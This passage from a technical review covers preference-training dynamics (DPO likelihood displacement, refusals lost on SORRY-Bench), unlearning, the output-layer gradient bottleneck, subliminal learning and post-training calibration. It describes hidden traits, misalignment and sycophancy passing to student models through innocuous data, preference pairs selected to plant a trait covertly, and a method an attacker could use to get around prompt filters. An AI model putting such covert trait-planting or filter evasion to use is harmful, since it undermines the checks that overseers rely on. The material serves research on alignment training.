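The example with tokens A to D omits the part of DPO that pushes the preferred response up. If both responses are single tokens and the logits are freely adjustable, a DPO step raises the preferred token's logit, lowers the rejected token's and leaves the others unchanged. If C is the preferred token and D the rejected one, a unit step raises C's probability from 0.009 to 0.024 and lowers A's to 0.887. The preferred token's probability can only rise, so softmax by itself doesn't produce likelihood displacement in this case.

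Razin and colleagues nevertheless found displacement in this case. Each of their prompts contained a statement and asked the model to say in one token whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one pair of answers. The table shows the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its largest drop, averaged over ten prompts.

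| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a space, "Yes" and its spellings |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "No", "yes", "Yeah" |
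| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "Sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest drop, for Llama's "Yes", is harmless because a reader would see "yes" instead. Drops are troubling when the two answers mean nearly the same thing. Training OLMo or Gemma to say "No" instead of "Never" raised the probability of "Yes". The same happened without the initial fine-tuning and with the DPO variant IPO. Earlier researchers blamed displacement on limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, or long responses. These experiments used one training example and one-token responses, which rules out the last two explanations and makes limited capacity an unlikely one.

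Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the geometry of the output rows. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction $w_+ - w_-$, the preferred token's row minus the rejected token's row. Any other token whose row points the same way gains too. Suppose the rows are $(2, 0)$ for "No", $(2, -1)$ for "Never" and $(-2, 1)$ for "Yes". "No" and "Never" share a large first number, which stands for disagreement. It cancels in the subtraction and leaves $(0, 1)$, a direction that does nothing for "No" but raises "Yes". If only the hidden state changes, training gives these probabilities:

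| Hidden state | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| (1, 2) | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| (1, 3) | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| (1, 4) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| (1, 5) | 0.27 | 0.002 | 0.73 |

The log-ratio of "No" to "Never" grows by 1 with every row of the table, so the DPO loss keeps falling while the model changes its answer to "Yes". In the real models, Razin and colleagues often found that a large part of $w_+ - w_-$ was perpendicular to the preferred token's row, as in this example. (Overlapping rows also link unrelated tokens in experiments on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's innocuous text.)

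### Similar responses and the loss of refusals

In longer responses, the preferred and rejected texts diverge, and from then on the model predicts their tokens in different contexts. The two gradients no longer cancel, so each push on a rejected token squeezes the distribution in its own context. If the hidden states in the preferred response's contexts are similar, the push affects them too. Razin and colleagues derive a score for this danger, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states before each token of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

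$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

The score is high when the two sums point the same way and the rejected response's sum is longer. The derivation treats every hidden state as a freely trainable vector and sets some coefficients to one because they were mostly positive in practice. Both are rough simplifications, so the score's usefulness depends on how well it predicts displacement in real training.

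To test it, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points of the ranking. Preferred responses consistently lost more probability in groups with higher scores. In the lowest-scoring groups, they gained probability. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the texts and the similarity of their final hidden states, did not predict displacement. However, CHES partly measures length. Over 99% of the products between hidden states were positive for Llama-3-8B, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score.

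The paper's most important experiment used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse more harmful requests. Both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts. A judge model marked refusals as better than compliance, and a reward model broke ties. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

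Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, so most of the training taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". The models had written these responses themselves, so using a model's own outputs doesn't reliably prevent displacement. Displacement can also occur without the misspecification described in the last section, since the loss can fall in this way even if the model could represent the ideal policy.

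When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised refusal rates above their starting values instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the rates fell again when they kept more. Most pairs of two refusals or two compliant responses had high scores, so a developer might get much of the benefit by keeping only pairs with one of each.

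Luo and colleagues repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT and found a much smaller drop in refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 77.0% on the training prompts and from 72.3% to 70.8% on the test prompts. The test difference seems to be a single prompt, since all their test figures are multiples of 1/65. They trained for one epoch at a low learning rate, and the difference in training settings probably explains the gap between the studies. DPO on such data can therefore cause the severe version of this failure, but it doesn't always do so.

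### Remedies that keep softmax

Since DPO's loss depends only on the gap, an obvious fix is to add a term that rewards the preferred response's own probability. Some versions add the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and another, DPOP, adds a penalty when the preferred response's probability falls below its reference value. In the refusal experiment, adding the fine-tuning loss prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusals more. Adding this loss can also make a model worse at following general instructions. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way, and its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, was 4.1%, compared with 18.8% before training and 21.7% after plain DPO. The difference was much smaller on Mistral-7B, 20.1% against 23.7%.

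Im and colleagues' own method keeps the pair's total probability constant. It adds the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi(y_w) + \bar\pi(y_l)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^2$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. They describe this as normalizing the reward. Softmax already normalizes the full distribution, though, so what the penalty really does is limit how much probability the pair can lose to all other responses. With it, Llama's average score on seven knowledge and reasoning tests rose by 3.0 points, whereas DPO had lowered it by 3.3.

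They also found that displacement is concentrated in a few tokens. Under DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the biggest drop within a response was typically around 10. This may be why DPO often improves a model's writing even as whole preferred responses become far less likely. A large drop in one token's probability is enough to make the whole response improbable, even if the other tokens' probabilities hardly change.

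Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the penalty for departing from the reference model. The KL penalty averages $t \log t$ over the reference model's responses, where $t$ is the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. Over all responses, this average is lowest when every $t$ is 1. But the DPO loss involves only the responses in the data. Pipano and colleagues prove that a penalty restricted to those responses leads to the same loss, and $t \log t$ on its own is lowest at $t = 1/e$, about 0.37. If any response outside the data has at least as high a reward, the optimum of this restricted problem cuts the pair's responses to 37% of their reference probability or less.

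The alternative, SquaredPO, uses $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. It works like DPO with a changing $\beta$. When a preferred response's probability falls to a tenth of its reference value, its $\beta$ becomes ten times as large. The theory shows only that this property is necessary to prevent displacement, and preferred responses still lost some probability in the experiments. But of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

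Mouiche and Bahi leave the penalty alone and weaken the push on rejected responses that are already unlikely. They multiply the rejected response's term in the loss by a gate

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 at $s = 0.2$, 0.5 at $s = 0.1$ and 0.007 near zero. A second version bases the gate on the response's least likely tokens. Preferred responses gained probability in all eight combinations of model and dataset that they tested. Other responses lost far less as well: unrelated ones fell by 1.4 to 3.9 in log-probability on Pythia-410M, compared with 27.6 under DPO. When the gate is nearly closed, the loss depends almost entirely on the preferred response, so gating probably works in part as an added likelihood term.

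Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, used a similar weight on models that describe images, along with a gentler first stage of fine-tuning. Their model's captions scored 142.6 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions, compared with 136.9 for DPO. They conclude that preference optimization itself is sound and that the uncontrolled push on rejected responses causes the problem.

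Luo and colleagues switch the optimizer to sharpness-aware minimization, which computes each gradient at slightly altered weights, where the loss is higher, and applies it to the original weights. This slows movement in directions where the loss curves strongly, which they show are the directions where squeezing is fastest. They alter only the output layer's weights in this step, which adds 2 to 3% to the training time. On a set of difficult chat prompts, the method raised Mistral-7B's win rate from 19.0% to 23.1%.

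| Remedy | What it changes | Measure | DPO | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHES filtering, as run by Luo and colleagues | The training pairs | Refusals on training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT | 77.0% | 84.6% |
| Fine-tuning loss, as run by Im and colleagues | Adds a reward for the preferred response's probability | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7% | 4.1% |
| Normalized rewards (Im and colleagues) | Holds the pair's total probability steady | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7% | 25.0% |
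| SquaredPO (Pipano and colleagues) | The penalty for leaving the reference | Win rate over the starting model after four epochs | 34.7% | 51.0% |
| Gating (Mouiche and Bahi) | The push on unlikely rejected responses | Log-probability change of preferred responses, Pythia-410M | −11.90 | +1.17 to +1.30 |
| Sharpness-aware steps (Luo and colleagues) | Where the optimizer computes the gradient | Refusals on training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT | 77.0% | 81.4% |

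These figures can't be used to rank the remedies, because most of the tests differ. The two refusal rows are comparable, and combining filtering with sharpness-aware steps did better than either alone, at 93.2%. Mouiche and Bahi also compared several loss functions on the same Pythia model. IPO reduced the drop in log-probability to 0.95, and Cal-DPO, which ties the implicit rewards to fixed targets, turned it into a gain of 1.03 without a gate. Extending the fine-tuning data before DPO, a remedy Ren and Sutherland had proposed, didn't help in this test (−12.20).

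A method can prevent displacement without learning the preferences well. SquaredPO avoided DPO's damage, but the judge preferred the trained model to the one it started from in only 51.0% of comparisons. After a single epoch, DPO was slightly ahead, at 51.8% to SquaredPO's 50.8%. The behavioral evidence for gating is also limited. AI judges preferred the gated models in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons, on only 30 prompts.

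Filtering also discards whatever the model could have learned from the similar pairs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to use these pairs in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*. Their method makes small random changes to the output layer, checks which ones make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and moves the weights in a direction estimated from those changes. This check requires the preferred response to become more likely, which the DPO loss does not. The paper reports better length-controlled win rates than existing methods on several model families.

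### Negative gradients in reinforcement learning

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training models on problems with checkable answers, has the model write several responses to each prompt. Training then pushes each response up or down according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The advantages always sum to zero, so the downward pushes are as strong in total as the upward ones.

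The model samples these responses itself, which limits squeezing. A token with probability 0.001 comes up about once in 1,000 draws, so the average push on it is a thousandth of the one in the first table. Most sampled tokens are likely ones, and pushing down a likely token tends to spread probability among the alternatives. The protection is partial, because an unlikely token still gets the full push whenever the model draws it. It also weakens if training reuses old samples after the model has changed.

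Similar hidden states remain a problem, because a wrong solution to a math problem often shares most of its steps with a correct one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes "lazy likelihood displacement" in GRPO, in which correct responses gain little probability from an update or even lose some. It groups the tokens in wrong answers by their influence on the correct answers and identifies tokens that training should not penalize. Leaving those tokens unpenalized improved the average results of several Qwen2.5 models on math benchmarks. The method resembles CHES filtering but works on individual tokens, and it also leaves softmax in place.

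### Unlearning by gradient ascent

The simplest way to make a model forget a text is to train it to increase its loss on that text. This method has no preferred response, so it is the pure push described at the start of this section. The push doesn't weaken as the token's probability $p$ falls, because the step on its logit is proportional to $1 - p$, which approaches 1. Ten unit steps against token D in the first table would cut token B's probability from 0.09 to about 6 in a million, even though the training targets only D.

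A memorized text starts out likely, however, so the early steps resemble the last column of that table, where every alternative gains probability. Squeezing begins once the text has become unlikely. This suggests stopping at that point, or gradually weakening the push as Mouiche and Bahi do, although they tested this in preference training, not unlearning.

Tests of unlearning should sample repeatedly and judge the meaning of the answers. Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of a forgotten answer from 0.9 to 0.01. Unlearning would look completely successful in a test that takes only the most likely answer, but 100 samples would have a 63% chance of including the forgotten answer at least once, and 1,000 samples would be nearly certain to include it. Angell and colleagues' counts of harmful responses, described earlier, show a similar gap in safety-trained models. The forgotten answer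 could also return in another form. When the probability of Llama's "Yes" fell to 0.03, the lost probability went to other spellings of the same word, which a check for the original token alone would have missed.

### What softmax is responsible for

The bare classifiers show that softmax alone is enough to cause squeezing when training only pushes outputs down. The harm depends on which output is most likely. If a model's most likely response is a refusal, pushing down one rare harmful response also suppresses other rare harmful responses that weren't in the training examples, but if the most likely response is harmful, the same step makes that response even more likely.

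Softmax alone does not explain why training on preference pairs can make the preferred response less likely. If the logits could be adjusted independently and each answer were one token, the preferred token would always gain probability. Its drop in Razin and colleagues' experiments must therefore come from the shared hidden state and the overlap between output rows. In longer responses, similar hidden states let the squeezing in one response's contexts spread to the other's. The loss function permits these drops because it depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities.

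These experiments show that developers can prevent most displacement by filtering the data or changing the loss, without replacing the softmax output layer. That layer can therefore represent a policy without displacement, and ordinary training can produce one, so the failure doesn't come from a limit on what the layer can represent. The experiments don't rule out a role for softmax, because they changed only the loss, the data or the optimizer. If displacement requires both a gap-only loss and competition between outputs, changing either one would prevent it.

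## Experiments on the output layer: lost gradients and linked tokens

Researchers have also measured what the output layer does during training, or altered it to see what changes. Some suspect that it blocks most of the training signal from reaching the rest of the network, and others that it links tokens, so that training on one token affects others.

### The error signal on its way back

Cross-entropy training computes an error for every token in the vocabulary: the token's probability, minus 1 if it was the correct token. Call this list of $V$ errors $g_z$. To adjust the hidden layers, training has to pass the errors back through the output matrix, which turns them into only $d$ numbers:

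$$g_h = W^\top g_z$$

The toy model from the first section has four tokens and two dimensions. Suppose the correct answer is "No". A unit gradient step that moves only the hidden state shifts it by (0.151, −0.795). The table compares the logit changes that the errors call for with the changes this step produces.

| Token | Row | Change the errors call for | Change that results |
|---|---|---|---|
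| Yes | (1, 1) | −0.644 | −0.644 |
| No | (1, 0) | +0.763 | +0.151 |
| Unsure | (0, 1) | −0.087 | −0.795 |
| end marker | (−1, 2) | −0.032 | −1.741 |

"No" gets only a fifth of its increase, and the end marker, whose error was tiny, falls the most. (Training also adjusts the rows, which corrects some of this.)

Godey and Artzi call this compression the gradient bottleneck. They measured it in five model families (GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3) on 10,000 web documents. Between 95 and 99% of the gradient's norm (its length as a vector) lay in directions that the output matrix does not pass back.

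The blocked and surviving parts of the gradient are perpendicular, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem. If the blocked part has 95% of the full gradient's length, the surviving part has $\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2}$, or 31%, rather than 5%. If the blocked part has 99%, the surviving part still has 14%. This is consistent with the cosine similarity of 0.1 to 0.3 that Godey and Artzi report between the full gradient and the surviving part. In the toy example, the matrix blocks 95% and passes 32%.

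Some compression is unavoidable. Godey and Artzi prove that the errors over a large set of contexts typically span nearly $V$ dimensions, whereas one training step can change the logits in at most $2d$. But a better choice of directions would keep more of the signal. In Pythia-1B, fewer than 1,000 directions carry 70% of the gradient, and real output matrices don't favor those directions. The correct token still gets the strongest push, but related tokens are pushed up too. When GPT-2 models learn that "May" follows "John Wayne was born on", the surviving gradient also pushes up other months, along with "Might", "Must" and "Mayhem".

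### Whether the lost part matters

To test whether the compression slows training, Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. All had the same hidden layers, 4,096 numbers wide, but the researchers varied the maximum rank of the output matrix from 32 to 4,096 by making it a product of two thinner matrices. The full-rank model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after only 700 million tokens, about 16 times faster.

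That factor comes from comparing the two extremes, and no one would build a large model with an output rank of 32. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 42.0% at rank 32 to 49.1% at rank 256, but then only to 50.5% at rank 2,048 and 50.8% at rank 4,096. Lowering the rank also restricts which distributions the model can represent, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from the backward path.

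*Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) separated the two effects. One group of models computed ordinary logits and updated the output matrix normally, but sent a lower-rank gradient back to the hidden layers. Another group had a low-rank output matrix, as in the original experiment. The table shows how much each change raised the validation loss, averaged over five runs.

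| Model | Rank kept | Only the backward path restricted | Low-rank output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level, width 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| Byte-level, width 32 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| Byte-level, width 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| Subword tokens, width 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

Restricting the backward path harmed training, but it accounts for only about a third to two thirds of the damage from a low-rank matrix. Murugan's larger model has 2.26 million parameters, so the proportions could well differ at realistic sizes. The test also removes gradient directions that normally get through, so it doesn't show whether a model would gain from receiving the directions its output matrix blocks.

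Murugan also points out that the blocked part of the gradient still trains the output matrix. Removing it from that matrix's update raised the loss by 0.625, more than any restriction in the table. Attempts to send the blocked part to the hidden layers by another route have mostly not helped. None of Murugan's attempts reliably improved on well-tuned ordinary training, and three fixes that Godey and Artzi tried slowed convergence.

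The repeated-symbol language is the other main evidence for a harmful bottleneck. Godey and Artzi trained a model with 106 million parameters, not counting its embeddings, on 41 million tokens of this language. With 16,384 symbols, the model repeated its starting symbol correctly. With 32,768, it began to make mistakes, and with 131,072, most of its output was wrong. Even then, each symbol occurred about 300 times in the training data.

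But each training text consisted of 64 copies of one symbol, so the model saw only about five separate texts per symbol. Murugan tested whether this matters with a very simple model that had to learn a fixed mapping from symbols to symbols. The model saw each symbol 128 times. It got every symbol right when these were 128 separate examples, but 26.6% right when they were two texts of 64 copies each. Too few examples could therefore explain much of the failure on the repeated-symbol language. They may not explain all of it, because Godey and Artzi's results hardly changed when their models used the same matrix for input and output. Copying should take fewer examples in such a model, since a symbol's input vector already matches its output row.

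The compression is real, but the evidence that it seriously harms pretraining is mixed. Neither study measures it during supervised fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning, so its effect on alignment training is unknown. It could be worse there because developers often fine-tune a model through small add-on matrices in its hidden layers and freeze the output matrix, so the blocked part of the gradient trains nothing.

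### Trained models fall short of what their rank allows

If models failed to match natural text because of the output layer's rank, even the best possible matrix of that rank should fit the text poorly. Izzo (2026) tested this in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, using about 84,000 contexts from the training data of the Pythia models. For each context, Izzo counted how often each token came next in the whole corpus. A model that could represent any distribution would minimize its pretraining loss by predicting these frequencies.

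Izzo then fitted the frequencies directly, without the network. Each context got its own vector of 2,560 numbers, the width of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and each token got its own row, all freely adjustable. This fit came far closer to the true frequencies than any of the trained Pythia models, including the largest, with 12 billion parameters. The result suggests that the errors guaranteed by the rank bound can be small. Izzo goes a little too far in rejecting the hypothesis of Yang and colleagues that natural language has a high rank, since a matrix can have full rank and still be close to one of low rank.

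The main weakness is the small sample of 84,000 contexts, compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions a Pythia model makes during training. Izzo leaves open whether the fit would remain good with many more contexts.

The gap between the free fit and the trained models must come from the hidden layers or from training. Chance explains part of this gap in the smallest model, where two training runs differ from each other more than they differ from the true frequencies. In the larger models that Izzo compared, the runs agree better with each other than with the data, so there is a systematic error. The models do especially badly on frequent contexts with many plausible continuations, much as Zucchet and colleagues found with artificial text. Either a gradient bottleneck or limits on what the hidden layers can compute could cause this.

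### Prompts that share their continuations

The rank bound covers only the next token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, asked whether something similar holds for everything a model might write after a prompt. They built matrices with one row per prompt. The columns contain the logits for the next token after the prompt followed by one of many possible continuations. Each matrix covered up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations.

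The output layer does not force this matrix to have a low rank. Each continuation leads to a new hidden state, so with $n$ continuations the rank could be as high as $nd$, or the number of prompts if that is smaller. Yet in all the models tested, a matrix of much lower rank approximated it well. This low-rank structure is absent at the start of pretraining but appears early in it. The approximation is not exact because the strength of successive directions declines slowly, roughly with the square root of their position, leaving a long tail of weak directions.

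As a result, a model's behavior after one prompt is close to a weighted sum of its behavior after other prompts. Golowich and colleagues used this to generate sensible continuations of a prompt by querying the model only on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. They note that an attacker might use this method to get around a prompt filter.

This structure also makes it harder to change one behavior without changing others. Suppose a model's logits after request A are close to the average of its logits after requests B and C, whatever the continuation. If training raises the logit of a refusal by 4 after A, and the relation still holds afterwards, then the refusal's logits after B and C must also rise by 4 on average. But training can break the relation by making an exception for A. This changes one row of the matrix, which raises its rank by at most one, and a model that already uses hundreds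 of directions probably has room for another. Low rank therefore makes side effects likely but not unavoidable. These measurements don't show how often post-training makes such exceptions.

### Tokens with similar rows

Single tokens have more direct links. If training moves the hidden state a distance $\varepsilon$ along the row of token $a$, the logit of token $b$ changes by

$$\Delta z_b = \varepsilon\, w_a \cdot w_b$$

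If two tokens' rows have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.5, raising one token's logit by 1 raises the other's by 0.5. In the last section, such overlaps let DPO make "Yes" more likely while training a model to prefer "No" over "Never". Researchers have studied these links most closely in experiments on subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A student model trained on these number-only lists came to prefer owls too, and misalignment can spread in the same way.

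Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that token entanglement explains this. A model has too few dimensions to give every token its own direction, so "owl" may share part of its direction with a number such as "087". A teacher that favors "owl" then writes "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to write "087" comes to favor "owl".

They found that numbers linked to an animal were usually more common in the lists written by teachers that loved that animal. Even without any training, telling the model Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23 raised the probability that it named the cat as its favorite animal from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, whereas training on number lists had worked for 7. If the signal sits in unlikely tokens, removing them should block it. When the teacher could write only tokens with a probability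 of at least 0.05, the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%, so unlikely tokens carry only part of the effect.

The similarity of output rows only weakly predicts these links. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) compared 18 animals with 1,110 numbers in two Llama models. The correlation between row similarity and the effect of a number prompt was 0.19 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.11 in the 70-billion-parameter model. The experiment prompted finished models, so it provides little evidence about training. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) does address training, and concludes that subliminal learning doesn't need general token entanglement. It traces the effect to a few positions in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens.

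### A masked token that comes back

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) tested the role of the output rows by editing them. Madl first trained a teacher, based on the small model Pythia-410M, to favor one word, such as "seven". A student built from the same base model then learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on random text. The training loss excluded "seven", so nothing directly taught the student to say it. All of the student's weights were trainable.

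The student learned to say it anyway. The probability of the masked word on neutral prompts rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5. The other words that gained most were "eight", "nine" and "six", whose rows resemble that of "seven". Madl then checked whether those neighbors were responsible:

| Condition | Probability of the masked word |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.00007 |
| After training with the word masked | about 0.5 |
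| Its row then made perpendicular to its neighbors' rows | below 0.001 |
| Its row then edited in random directions | about 0.5 |
| Its 100 nearest neighbors masked too | 0.03 |
| 100 random words of similar frequency masked too | 0.49 |

The edit left the model's other predictions on ordinary text essentially unchanged. The edit alone isn't conclusive, because it also shortens the word's row, which makes it harder for the word to rank first. Madl acknowledges this, and the tests that mask the neighbors avoid the problem because they don't change the row. Adding probability to the neighbors without any trained teacher also raised the masked word, to as much as 0.13. Together, these results are strong evidence that similar rows carried the preference.

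The same thing happened with brand names, which reached an average probability of 0.40 after training that masked them. Leaving a word out of the training targets is therefore a poor way to keep a model from favoring it. But the row edit suppresses a single known word with few side effects, so linked rows don't rule out targeted suppression.

The leak grew with size in the Pythia family, and the model with the fewest dimensions per vocabulary token, Gemma-3-270M, leaked least. A shortage of dimensions would produce the opposite pattern, so it doesn't seem to determine how strong the leak is. The rows of number words probably resemble each other mainly because the words occur in similar contexts, and a wider hidden state wouldn't change that.

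Madl also found an effect of linked tokens in a model that had gone through ordinary post-training. Compared with its base model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct gives more probability to a group of words that includes "always", "usually" and "avoid". Moving a word's row away from its neighbors removed the increase, but a random edit did not. The result was too unstable to confirm in the 7-billion-parameter version.

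The results were different for sycophancy, meaning agreement with users' false claims. Madl trained a sycophantic version of Gemma-3-1B as the teacher and masked words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" while training the student. The student still picked up 63% of the teacher's effect, and masking the neighbors of those words only reduced this to 59%. Training just the hidden layers transferred 66%, while training just the output layer transferred 8%, or 21% after longer training. A general tendency like this seems to be stored mostly in the hidden layers, so editing output rows would not remove it.

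### The rival account: low-rank fine-tuning

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, blame the training method. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a common and cheap way to fine-tune. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a product of two thin matrices,

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $r$ is the rank of the product and $\alpha$ scales it. The original experiments with open models used rank 8.

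Nief and colleagues repeated the animal experiments on Qwen2.5-7B with 10,000 number lists and many ranks. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It peaked at rank 8 for cats and at rank 64 for eagles and owls. For wolves, the share of answers that mentioned the animal was 8.9% before training, 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512.

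The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The 50.4% figure came from training and testing with Qwen's default prompt, which tells the model that it is Qwen. With no system prompt during testing, the figure was 12.9%. Switching off the LoRA matrices only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect, and switching them on only there preserved most of it. The early hidden layers accounted for most of the effect.

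The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Madl trained every weight and still saw a large effect, so LoRA can't be the cause of that leak. But Madl's students learned from the teacher's probabilities for closely related words, whereas the students of Nief and colleagues had to learn an animal preference from numbers. Madl also tried a version closer to the original experiment, using a favorite digit and number lists written by the teacher. The masked digit became about 110 times as likely, but its probability only reached 0.017, and Madl doesn't claim that similar rows are the main cause there.

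The results of Nief and colleagues are evidence against token entanglement as a full explanation of the original owl experiment. LoRA leaves the output rows frozen in these experiments, so the similarity between "owl" and "087" is the same at every rank and with every system prompt, and it can't explain why the effect appears in some of these settings and not others. Linked rows may still influence which numbers can carry a preference, while the training method determines whether the student picks it up.

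Calling the effect an artifact may be too strong, though. Nief and colleagues say that they tried only some training settings, and the effect might survive full fine-tuning under others. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also produced the effect without LoRA matrices in the hidden layers, by training only the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network. This worked better than training only the output matrix, which is further evidence against the output rows as the main route.

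Preference training can also have hidden effects of this kind. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) traces them to a linear structure in models' logits, similar to the one Golowich and colleagues measured. The paper uses a score based on that structure to select ordinary preference pairs, and a student model trained on them with DPO can pick up a hidden trait. Checking each pair for explicit mentions of the trait would probably not reveal the selection, because the signal is in which pairs the dataset contains.

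## Measurements of calibration and temperature after post-training

Pretrained language models are often well calibrated, and post-training often makes them overconfident. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made this widely known by showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards. Open models released since then show the same change. The softmax is the same before and after post-training, so it can't explain the change alone, though it could still contribute.

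### Confidence before and after

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, checked the next-token calibration of 45 checkpoints from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families. They adjusted each model's probabilities after training and measured how much this lowered its loss on held-out text. The adjustment would help a badly calibrated model a lot, but it lowered no checkpoint's loss by more than 0.34%.

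Even a constant prediction can be perfectly calibrated, so these models could still be missing a lot. For any calibrated model $q$, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$L(q) = H(Y \mid X) + I(Y; X \mid q_X)$$

Here $X$ is the context and $Y$ is the next token. The first term is the unpredictability of the text itself, and the second is the information in the context that the model's prediction misses. Calibration does not change the second term.

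In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the effect of post-training on six open-weight models. They used MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions, and took the probabilities of the letters A to D as the model's confidence. They ran the post-trained models both with and without the chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

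| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised calibration error by 13.1 percentage points on average, and the template added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 and 1.1 points respectively. The worst case was Gemma 3 4B, which got 58% of the questions right with the template. If it had been completely certain of every answer, its confidence would have exceeded its accuracy by 42 percentage points, which is about the error the study reports.

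These pairs are better evidence than comparisons between unrelated models, because the two models in each pair share the same architecture and pretraining. They make a representation failure very unlikely, because the pretrained version can express moderate confidence in one of four letters and post-training doesn't remove any dimensions or tokens. The comparison doesn't rule out an interaction in which softmax turns some feature of post-training into overconfidence.

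In a second experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues kept even the weights fixed. They showed each post-trained model a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. They tested all four answer options, including the wrong ones. Confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn by 16 points when they measured it from the probability of "true", by 18 when the model stated a percentage, and by 27 when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". The effect varied a lot between models. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B and 1.5 in Llama 3.1 70B.

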